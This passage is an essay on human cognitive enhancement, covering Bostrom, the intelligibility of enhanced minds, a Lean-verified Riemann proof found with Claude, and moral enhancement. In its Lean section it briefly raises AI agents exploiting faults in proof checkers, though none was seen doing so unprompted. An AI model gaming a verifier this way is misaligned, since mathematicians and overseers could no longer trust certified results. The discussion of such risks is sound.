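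Bostrom thinks much would remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty and truth, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers already do when they use clubs to get the ball into the hole instead of carrying it there.

Such a world would leave more room for understanding than for discovery. Nobody could hope to be the first to prove an important theorem. But a student who works out today why the Pythagorean theorem is true still gains the insight, even though others proved it thousands of years ago.

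An argument in Bostrom's earlier paper supports this distinction. He asks whether a posthuman ability would be worth less if someone got it without effort. An Olympic medal is valuable only if the athlete won it fairly, but health is valuable however a patient recovers it. Bostrom thinks posthuman abilities are like health. Understanding is mostly like health too, while the honour of a discovery is more like the medal. Machines that can discover everything would therefore take away one of the great rewards of intellectual life, but understanding the world would still be worthwhile.

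### Minds that work and enjoy nothing

Competition could bring the two kinds of value into conflict. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers a future in which minds can run on computers, copy themselves and change their own design. Those that produce the most can pay for the most copies. Music, humour, play and idle curiosity use time and computing power, so minds that give them up will multiply faster. In one of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised programs, until the economy could be full of intelligence but no conscious being is left to enjoy it.

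Even a small disadvantage in growth compounds. Imagine two equally large populations of such minds. One puts everything into growth and doubles every year. The other spends a tenth of its resources on things it enjoys, so it completes only nine doublings in ten years. After ten years it is half the size of its rival, and after a century about a thousandth. The minds that enjoy themselves have still grown enormously in number, but if both populations depend on a limited supply of energy, their rivals could eventually outbid them for it.

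The most productive minds might still enjoy something. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a typical emulated worker would suffer or enjoy its work. He warns readers not to judge by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because a mind built for the work could feel very differently. Among humans, people who enjoy a subject often learn it better, and curiosity leads to discoveries that nobody would have thought to pay for. If the same is true of other minds, competition would preserve some of the enjoyment of thinking.

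Evolution has also produced cooperation, loyalty and a taste for beauty, all under intense competition. But Bostrom suspects that humour and art spread partly because they took time and energy, and so showed off a good brain. If buyers and partners could inspect a mind's abilities directly, such displays would be wasted effort. So the fact that these faculties evolved gives little assurance that they would survive.

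Bostrom considers coordination as a remedy. In the example above, a tax that slowed the faster population's growth by a tenth would keep the two populations level forever. Bostrom thinks that enforcing it everywhere would require a "singleton", his term for a single authority at the highest level, established before the minds that enjoy nothing became too powerful to tax. Such an authority would also be dangerous, because it would have to decide which kinds of mind were worth protecting, and no competitor could correct a bad choice.

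## Could ordinary minds understand enhanced ones?

An authority would have to understand different kinds of mind before deciding which to protect. A patient choosing an enhanced doctor, or a voter considering an enhanced candidate, would also need to understand that person's mind. Understanding a mind can mean predicting what it will do, following its reasons, checking its results or knowing its motives. People can often do one of these without the others, so they might understand an enhanced mind well in one way and hardly at all in another.

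### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

After publishing a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, Vernor Vinge tried to write one about an enhanced human. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes the letter and explains the difficulty with chess. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. Similarly, an author cannot write out the thoughts of a character smarter than any human.

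But a weaker player can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. His best guess at either player's next move would be the best move he could find himself, but he would still bet on Kasparov. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a spectator guessing at random would get 40 moves in a row right about once in 10⁶² attempts. If Kasparov's rating were 200 points higher than his opponent's, the same spectator could safely offer odds of about three to one on him.

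Arbital's entry adds an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the spectator would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs. But a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably better than anything the spectator had considered.

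Such predictions work only if the spectator knows what the player wants. Chess makes this easy because the rules define winning. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to catch his flight because he knows the friend wants him to. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the friend's knowledge of the city would make missing it more likely. Likewise, a patient should be more hopeful after a strange prescription from an enhanced doctor who wants them to recover, while a person being sued should worry about a strange move by the other side's enhanced lawyer.

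Chess also limits what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock over the board. An enhanced person would have no such limits and many aims, some of them private. Ordinary people could expect such a person to be good at achieving those aims, but that prediction has little content unless they know something about what the aims are.

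### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians recently checked a result almost completely while following very little of the reasoning behind it. Prime numbers thin out in a fairly regular way, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in this estimate to the points where a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero. His hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if Riemann was right, the error is always less than

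√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

once *x* is above about 2,700. Below a million million there are about 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by less than 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as computer code. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a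 day, would take about 16 years.

Computers needed about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it.
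2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The proof depends on nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results, and a separate check found that they assume only Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition, which also passed the checks, has about 76,000 lines, and the same reader could finish it in less than four weeks.

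### What a checker certifies

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the basic rules of logic. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't show which lines contain the important ideas or why the theorem is true.

People also have to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. A short piece of Lean code seems to state this, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but could accept a proof of a statement that an error had made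 too easy.

Buzzard adds that of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Some statements are also hard to read. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks in the mathematics of symmetry. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. An enhanced mathematician could create the same problem by proving theorems about ideas that nobody else has mastered, and ordinary people would then know that a theorem was true without understanding what it meant.

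The checkers themselves can have faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI systems have become very good at finding such faults and found some in Lean in 2026. Con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under the close supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, so one product of an AI model helped to certify another. The circularity is limited because other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

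Explaining the Riemann proof is taking longer than certifying it did. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into fourteen parts and outlines it in three sentences. Roughly, a zero off Riemann's line would push a certain weighted count of primes too high, and the proof shows that in some very long stretches of numbers the count never gets that high. Mathematicians already understood why such a bound would be enough. The difficult part is the proof of the bound, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide for human readers, written with AI help, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

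A proof can also be easier to read than to check. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, people using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

Mathematicians would like both a certificate and an explanation, but the two may not match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the computer had not checked the argument people were reading. Enhanced people could cause similar confusion if they reached a conclusion in one way and then, to be helpful, explained it in a simpler way that doesn't quite work.

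### Advice without a checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians agree on exact statements and on the rules for getting from one to the next. Few other subjects have either kind of agreement. If an enhanced economist recommended a new tax system, no program could confirm that it would make people better off, partly because people disagree about what "better off" means.

Experiments can sometimes do a similar job. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century because patients who take it tend to do better, though researchers still don't fully know why. A drug designed by an enhanced chemist could go through the same trials as any other, even if the doctors running them didn't understand its chemistry. But a trial needs many similar patients and an outcome that appears fairly soon. Decisions about wars, constitutions or dangerous technologies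 rarely have either comparable cases or quick results.

The EA Forum essay *Playing in the dark* uses the Vietnam War as a warning. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought in brilliant young analysts, known as the Whiz Kids. Records of the deliberations show careful reasoning at every step, yet the war was a catastrophe. The analysts had no reliable measure of progress. American commanders relied heavily on counts of enemy dead, which soldiers could inflate and which did not show whether the United States was winning. The example shows that intelligence does not make up for bad feedback, but it can't show whether much cleverer advisers would have noticed the problem sooner.

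An adviser's track record can partly substitute for checking the advice. Suppose a good ordinary adviser is right on about 60 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and an enhanced one claims to be right on about 80 per cent. If the claim is true, it would typically take about 33 decisions for the record to favour 80 per cent over 60 per cent by 20 to 1. A hospital could collect that many in a week, but a government that makes one comparable decision a year would need three decades.

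### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

When nobody can check a result, people have to rely more on following the reasons for it. The best direct evidence that they can learn reasons from a stronger mind comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

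AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its network. The researchers searched those numbers for patterns that distinguished the plans it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples. They had no words for most of these patterns, so they taught each one through chess puzzles.

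Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's answers and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
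|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one early puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had missed this but called the move clever after seeing the continuation.

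Other ideas were harder to learn. In one, AlphaZero accepts being a pawn behind in return for more space. A grandmaster found its move in an early puzzle but missed the finer points of the plan. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

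The study was small, the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing the answers. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to guess that AlphaZero would do something unnatural. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that another program could learn, which removed those most likely to be too hard for a human. Their results show that the best human players can probably learn some of a stronger mind's ideas, but they don't show what share, or whether an ordinary club player could learn any of them.

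A weaker mind may also understand a reason but be unable to use it. A grandmaster may avoid a complicated position because the risk of a mistake is too high, while AlphaZero can calculate its way through. A move that is right for AlphaZero would then be wrong for the grandmaster. An enhanced surgeon could explain perfectly why a difficult operation is best, and an ordinary surgeon could agree but still be wise not to attempt it.

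### How far ahead can a leader be?

Differences in intelligence between people might make cooperation difficult long before anyone becomes incomprehensible. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that a leader can be too clever for a group. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group below that level. Simonton assumed that people more than one standard deviation below the leader cannot follow what the leader says. He also assumed that everyone above the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence is then the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

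[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

This is greatest when *z* is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. On an IQ scale, the ideal leader would be about 18 points above the group's average.

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), Antonakis, House and Simonton tested this on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 colleagues rated how often the managers behaved like good leaders, for example by inspiring people or setting a clear strategy. The researchers expected the managers' subordinates to have an average IQ of about 106, so the ratings should have peaked for managers with an IQ of 124. They peaked at about 120 and were clearly falling by about 128. Ratings of how effective the managers were followed a similar curve.

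The finding is weak evidence about minds beyond human genius. Only 171 of the 379 managers took the intelligence test, which lasted 12 minutes. Their average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a normal curve, only about a dozen were above 128. The researchers also fitted a curve that must keep falling ever more steeply once it turns down, so neither the data nor the curve shows what happens at an IQ of 160.

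The ratings also measured how leaders seemed to others, which can differ from how well they performed. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55 between estimates of American presidents' intelligence and historians' judgements of their performance, although the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

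Simonton also assumed in his model that leaders do not simplify what they say. He thought simplifying would seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others, but good teachers often do it. An enhanced person might be unusually good at it, particularly if the enhancement improved storytelling or humour as well as general intelligence.

The model implies that an enhanced leader might lose critics as well as followers, and losing the critics could be more dangerous. If a leader is three standard deviations above the average in intelligence, only about 2 per cent of the group would be less intelligent but still able to follow, and only one person in 740 would be more intelligent and so able to criticise the leader. Both shares shrink towards zero as the leader's intelligence rises further.

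### Testing a claim to superior intelligence

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* asks its readers to trust a mind they cannot understand. In *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, Andy Miah (2007), a British scholar who writes about the ethics of enhancement, answers an early version of it in the voice of an ordinary present-day human. He asks who nominated the writer to speak for everyone, and says he needs some reason to trust that the writer is who it claims to be. He tries to understand its claim to greater intelligence and wonders whether to demand answers to questions humanity has never resolved. He half hopes there will be no answers, because people who believed themselves superior to others have done great harm.

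Miah could have demanded an answer he could check, such as the two prime factors of a 617-digit number that the security company RSA had published as a challenge. In 2007 nobody could find them, though any computer could multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second. A correct answer would have shown that the writer had remarkable abilities, or at least remarkable computers, but not that life in Utopia is good or that the writer wanted to help. Those claims matter most to a reader deciding whether to follow the letter's advice, and they are much harder to test.

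Miah makes this point with a joke in his postscript, where a second letter arrives, apparently from the first writer's successors, claiming that everything has gone wrong and that the first letter is meant to mislead its readers. If both writers are far cleverer than the reader, their cleverness gives the reader no reason to believe one over the other. The reader would need independent evidence about their motives, which neither letter provides.

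### Would small steps keep minds intelligible?

Bostrom's letter partly answers this. Its writer tells the reader that "you don't have to understand what I think and feel", because it is enough to start in the right direction and go one step at a time. The writer promises that the reader will never meet an impassable barrier or have to take a sudden leap, and that there will always be further to go. Miah also expects gradual progress, but asks how people would know when they had become wise enough for the next stage.

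The size of the steps depends on the method. Choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points, which is less than the average difference of about 12 points between siblings. Parents who used this method would therefore find their children no harder to understand than many parents do now. A strong amplification of 30 to 50 points would be two or three times the gap that Simonton thought a leader could bridge, though he assumed this limit rather than measuring it.

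Even a small step in enhancement requires some trust. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who approves the design of a more capable successor has to do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do. But people one step below an enhanced person could check much of that person's work, follow most of the reasons behind it and perhaps learn others, as the grandmasters did. Before anyone took another step, they could also compare the person's promises with what happened.

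This would keep neighbouring levels intelligible to each other, but not the two ends. Ten steps of 7 points add up to 70, and anyone who had stayed at the starting level would depend on the people in between to explain what those at the top were doing. Explanations lose something each time someone simplifies them, and if each level passed on 90 per cent of what mattered, only about 35 per cent would remain after ten steps. A formal proof loses nothing, because a computer can check it for someone at any level. Knowledge of motives would probably lose the most, since it depends on long acquaintance and cannot be written out line by line.

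The arrangement also requires people to remain at each level long enough to learn from the level above. Embryo selection would allow about 25 years for each step. Emulated minds that ran a thousand times faster than a brain might take several steps in a month, while the people below them were still studying the first.

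## Could anyone steer enhanced minds?

People who understood only part of what an enhanced mind was doing would still want a way to stop it from doing harm. Families, schools and courts now steer most people well enough, partly because few individuals can do enormous damage. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would let more individuals do such damage. Faster scientific progress would give more people access to weapons of mass destruction, and among billions of people a few would always be willing to use them. They concluded that humans urgently need better moral motives as well as better minds.

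### Why harm is easier than benefit

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but never get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, while deliberately spreading it would take far less time and knowledge. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly every card stays in place. If something depends on 100 conditions, an attacker has to break only one, while its protectors must maintain them all. Even if they maintain each one with 99 per cent reliability, all 100 hold only 37 per cent of the time.

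The most extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody can guarantee that such life will continue forever.

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the asymmetry between harming and helping implausible. His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, probably saving them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are very rare, and that stopping one attack does not rule out another.

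Benson-Tilsen drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same premise. He argued that because harm is easy, extra intelligence should mostly help people who want to do something difficult and good. Both arguments can be right about different kinds of harm. Anyone can drive into a crowd, so intelligence adds little to that threat. But suppose that designing some new weapon takes an IQ of 145. If everyone gained 15 points, the number of people able to design it would rise about seventeenfold. The number able to design defences might rise just as much, but that may not be enough if defence is harder.

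People's motives would have to improve enormously to remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Suppose a million people have it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is 63 per cent. Halving each person's chance lowers the total only to 39 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would require cutting each person's chance a hundredfold. Keeping the necessary materials away from 99 per cent of those people would also lower the total to 1 per cent, without changing anyone's character.

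### Has knowledge made people more violent?

The science journalist Ronald Bailey thinks history counts against the argument. In the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, he notes that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, while knowledge grew enormously. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and over roughly the same period wars between countries became rarer.

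Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as tribal warfare. But they reply that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could be catastrophic. If attacks became 40 times rarer, as English murders did, but each killed a thousand times as many people, expected deaths would still rise twenty-fivefold. Bailey's figures are good evidence that more knowledge does not make people crueller. They are little evidence about the risk of the rare catastrophe that worries Persson and Savulescu, because nobody could have compiled such figures after an Ultimate Harm.

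### Could people be made more moral?

Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core of morality. They argue that both have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them. Education can teach people what is right, they say, but people often know this and still fail to do it. Harris has more faith in education. He thinks racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, which reasoning can correct. He also doubts that any treatment could remove bad hostility and leave the good kind, such as anger at someone who tortures the innocent.

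Research on existing treatments supports Harris's doubt. The review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports that drugs have small to moderate effects on empathy, which depend heavily on the situation and rarely last outside structured therapy. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, once looked promising, but an analysis of more than 1,100 people found only small effects. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that greater empathy might make people treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Such a treatment could make people kinder in clinical tests and still make wars more likely.

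In 2008 Persson and Savulescu also wrote that safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who need it most would be least likely to want it. Harris objects that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu answer that a thoroughly decent person already finds cruelty psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks such a person less free. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they go further and defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only the atrocious ones.

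Their answer deals with free will better than with government. A state that could alter every citizen's motives could also define obedience as a virtue. The change would be very hard to reverse, because the people who might have objected would no longer want to. According to Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), the philosopher Vojin Rakić argued that compulsory enhancement would itself be a form of Ultimate Harm, and Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from compulsion.

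Gibson suggests a voluntary programme that would work like vaccination. People pick up bad behaviour from each other, so it would stop spreading if enough people were resistant. In the standard model of an epidemic, if each case infects *R* others, the infection dies out once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. If each wrongdoer influenced three people, two-thirds of the population would need the treatment. This might reduce corruption or street violence, but it would do little about a lone attacker, who needs no followers. Concern about such attackers led Persson and Savulescu to favour compulsion.

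Critics also accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to hold back science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement, which still has to be invented. Persson and Savulescu agree that the research is necessary. They say they called progress worse only "in one respect", and they want both kinds of enhancement at once. In practice, cognitive enhancement is well ahead, since companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence but none sells a treatment that reliably makes people good.

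### How institutions could lose their hold

Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about a few wicked people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen considers how society could lose control of enhanced people who are not wicked. He warns that he does not believe many of the arguments he lists, although some give him real pause. He particularly fears reckless AI research, but most of the arguments apply to any dangerous work.

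Schools, inspectors and courts have long experience with ordinary people, but they might be worse at teaching values to enhanced people, persuading them that something is dangerous, noticing when they are lying or overconfident, or carrying out punishments. Enhanced people might also find few friends or suitable jobs, and might decide that society is too badly run to deserve their cooperation.

Control could fail suddenly. Benson-Tilsen compares it with enforcing the law against tax evasion and film piracy, which can collapse once evaders get far enough ahead. Suppose a fraud earns £1 million and carries a fine of £5 million. If inspectors catch a quarter of offenders, the expected fine is £1.25 million, more than the fraud earns. If cleverer offenders cut that share to 15 per cent, the expected fine falls to £750,000, and the fraud becomes profitable on average for everyone who can manage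 it.

Institutions have some protection, because they rarely depend on one official outwitting one suspect. People detect lies only slightly better than chance even now, which is why auditors ask for bank records and courts call witnesses. Governments could also employ enhanced inspectors. But neither records nor intelligence is enough unless officials are willing to investigate. The analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned American regulators about Bernard Madoff's investment fund from 2000 onwards, and they failed to uncover the fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

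Benson-Tilsen also suggests the first people to use enhancement may be unusually reckless, since cautious people would wait. Parents who ignore the rules might raise children who ignore them too. A government that forced enhancement on its citizens might also force them into dangerous research, and enhanced people who suffered persecution might stop caring about everyone else.

Surveys give this worry mixed support. Psychologists group manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy together as the "Dark Triad". Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi (2020), in *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement*, surveyed 326 American employees to see whether people with these traits view enhancement more favourably. *Human enhancement and personality* reports that earlier research had found such a link, and that psychopathy and manipulativeness also went with approval of mind uploading.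 But none of the three traits predicted acceptance in the two studies in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*. All these surveys measure opinions, and approving of a treatment is much easier than taking it. Recklessness probably has little effect on whether people take a treatment that is safe and legal, but much more if it is dangerous or banned.

A large group of early users could also become too united. If they grew up together, they might make the same mistakes and fail to correct each other, while the public trusted them too much to object. Suppose each enhanced adviser is right about 80 per cent of decisions. If nine of them make mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 98 per cent of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80 per cent of the time. A majority vote of seventeen independent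 ordinary advisers would do as well, even if each were right only 60 per cent of the time. A society that replaced its many disagreeing experts with one like-minded enhanced group could therefore end up no better advised, and that group would be much harder to remove from power.

Even a varied group might be more capable than wise. The philosopher Mark Walker, in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, worries about people who are superb at physics but pig-headed and supremely confident. He thinks enhancement would work better if it also increased modesty and self-reflection, but says hardly anyone is working on enhancing those traits.

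### Do humans come already aligned?

Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about enhanced people than about machines. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, while an AI system that talks like a person might have entirely different drives. There would still be the familiar problem of getting people with their own interests to do the job they were given. They expect this to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fearing a seizure of power is reasonable.

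The comparison with machines is persuasive for embryo selection, which only picks among combinations of genes that two parents could have passed on anyway. But the motives humans share include ambition, revenge and loyalty to one's own side, and sharing them has not prevented dictatorships. Dictators have needed soldiers, clerks and police who might refuse an order, and they have eventually died. Enhanced rulers who needed fewer helpers, or lived much longer, would be harder to remove even if their motives were ordinary.

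Calling the problem institutional is therefore reassuring only if the institutions keep working, and most of Benson-Tilsen's list describes ways they might stop. Yudkowsky and Soares have a small, carefully chosen team in mind, while Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement is available to anyone. A well-designed institution could plausibly supervise a few hundred people whose characters it had examined, but it could not examine millions.

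### Does intelligence make people cooperate?

Experiments on cooperation show how much shared motives might achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) describes experiments in which students played this game repeatedly for money. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another.

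Without telling the students, Proto and colleagues sorted some of them by their scores on a reasoning test and let the higher scorers play only each other. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the higher scorers' rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the lower scorers' rate stayed at about 40 per cent. The higher scorers did not seem to be nicer people, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel good.

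Self-interest explains the result better. After each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If one betrays the other in the first round and the other then stops cooperating, the betrayer can expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. The more able students were better at keeping this later loss in mind when betrayal offered an immediate gain.

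When the researchers cut the continuation probability to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. A game then lasts only two rounds on average, so the possible loss from trusting the wrong partner is larger relative to the possible gain from cooperating. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until betrayed, starting by cooperating is the better choice in the longer game when at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperators, but in the shorter game the share must be at least 38 per cent. Proto and colleagues concluded that more intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators.

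The same experiments offer little support for moral enhancement. More agreeable or conscientious students cooperated more, but the effect faded during the session. When students of different ability played together without knowing each other's scores, cooperation rose among all of them and their earnings converged, possibly because the more able students taught the others by example.

People would often know who was enhanced, though, and that changes how people behave. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) showed some players their own intelligence score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, this cut the odds that the higher-scoring player would start by cooperating by almost 80 per cent, which the researchers estimated as a fall in probability of about 12.5 percentage points. The lower-scoring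 players lost money in those opening rounds, while the higher-scoring players did not lose significantly.

In another game, both players wanted to agree, but each preferred a different agreement. When scores were visible, the more able players insisted on their own preference more often, and the pairs agreed less often. This effect disappeared when the less favoured player stood to earn much less. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the less able players were then less willing to give way, which discouraged the more able ones from insisting.

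These were students playing for about 12 euros, and their abilities differed far less than those of ordinary and strongly enhanced people would. More importantly, every player could punish every other. Cooperating with a partner who punishes betrayal pays only if

48 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 50 + *δ* × *P* / (1 − *δ*)

where *δ* is the continuation probability and *P* is what the betrayer earns in each later round. In the experiment *P* was 25, and cooperation paid easily. If one player were so capable that the other's anger barely mattered, and *P* were 49, betrayal would pay however long the game lasted. So the evidence suggests that greater intelligence helps people of similar power to cooperate, but it gives no assurance that the powerful will treat the weak well out of self-interest. That would depend on whether they cared about them.

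### Would enhanced people keep their values?

Someone who cared about others before enhancement might stop caring afterwards. This would be an example of value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Learning alone often changes only how people apply their values. A woman who learns that lobsters probably feel pain may stop boiling them because she already cared about pain. New abilities could change the values themselves, even if nobody intended it. For example, an enhanced man who lost touch with his old friends might gradually care less about what happened to them.

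A treatment can also act on motives directly. Doctors prescribe drugs that mimic dopamine to help people with Parkinson's disease move, but these drugs also change what some patients want. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that, among 3,090 patients, 17 per cent of those who took the drugs had problems such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't.

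In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates the risk of value drift much higher for whole brain emulation than for other methods. An emulation has to rebuild the human brain, while gene editing or an implant starts from a working one. The structures beneath the cortex, which play a large part in emotion and desire, are more varied than the cortex, so they would take more work to model. Developers would probably fill gaps in their knowledge by trying settings until the emulation worked, whereas a child's brain fills in such details by growing up among people.

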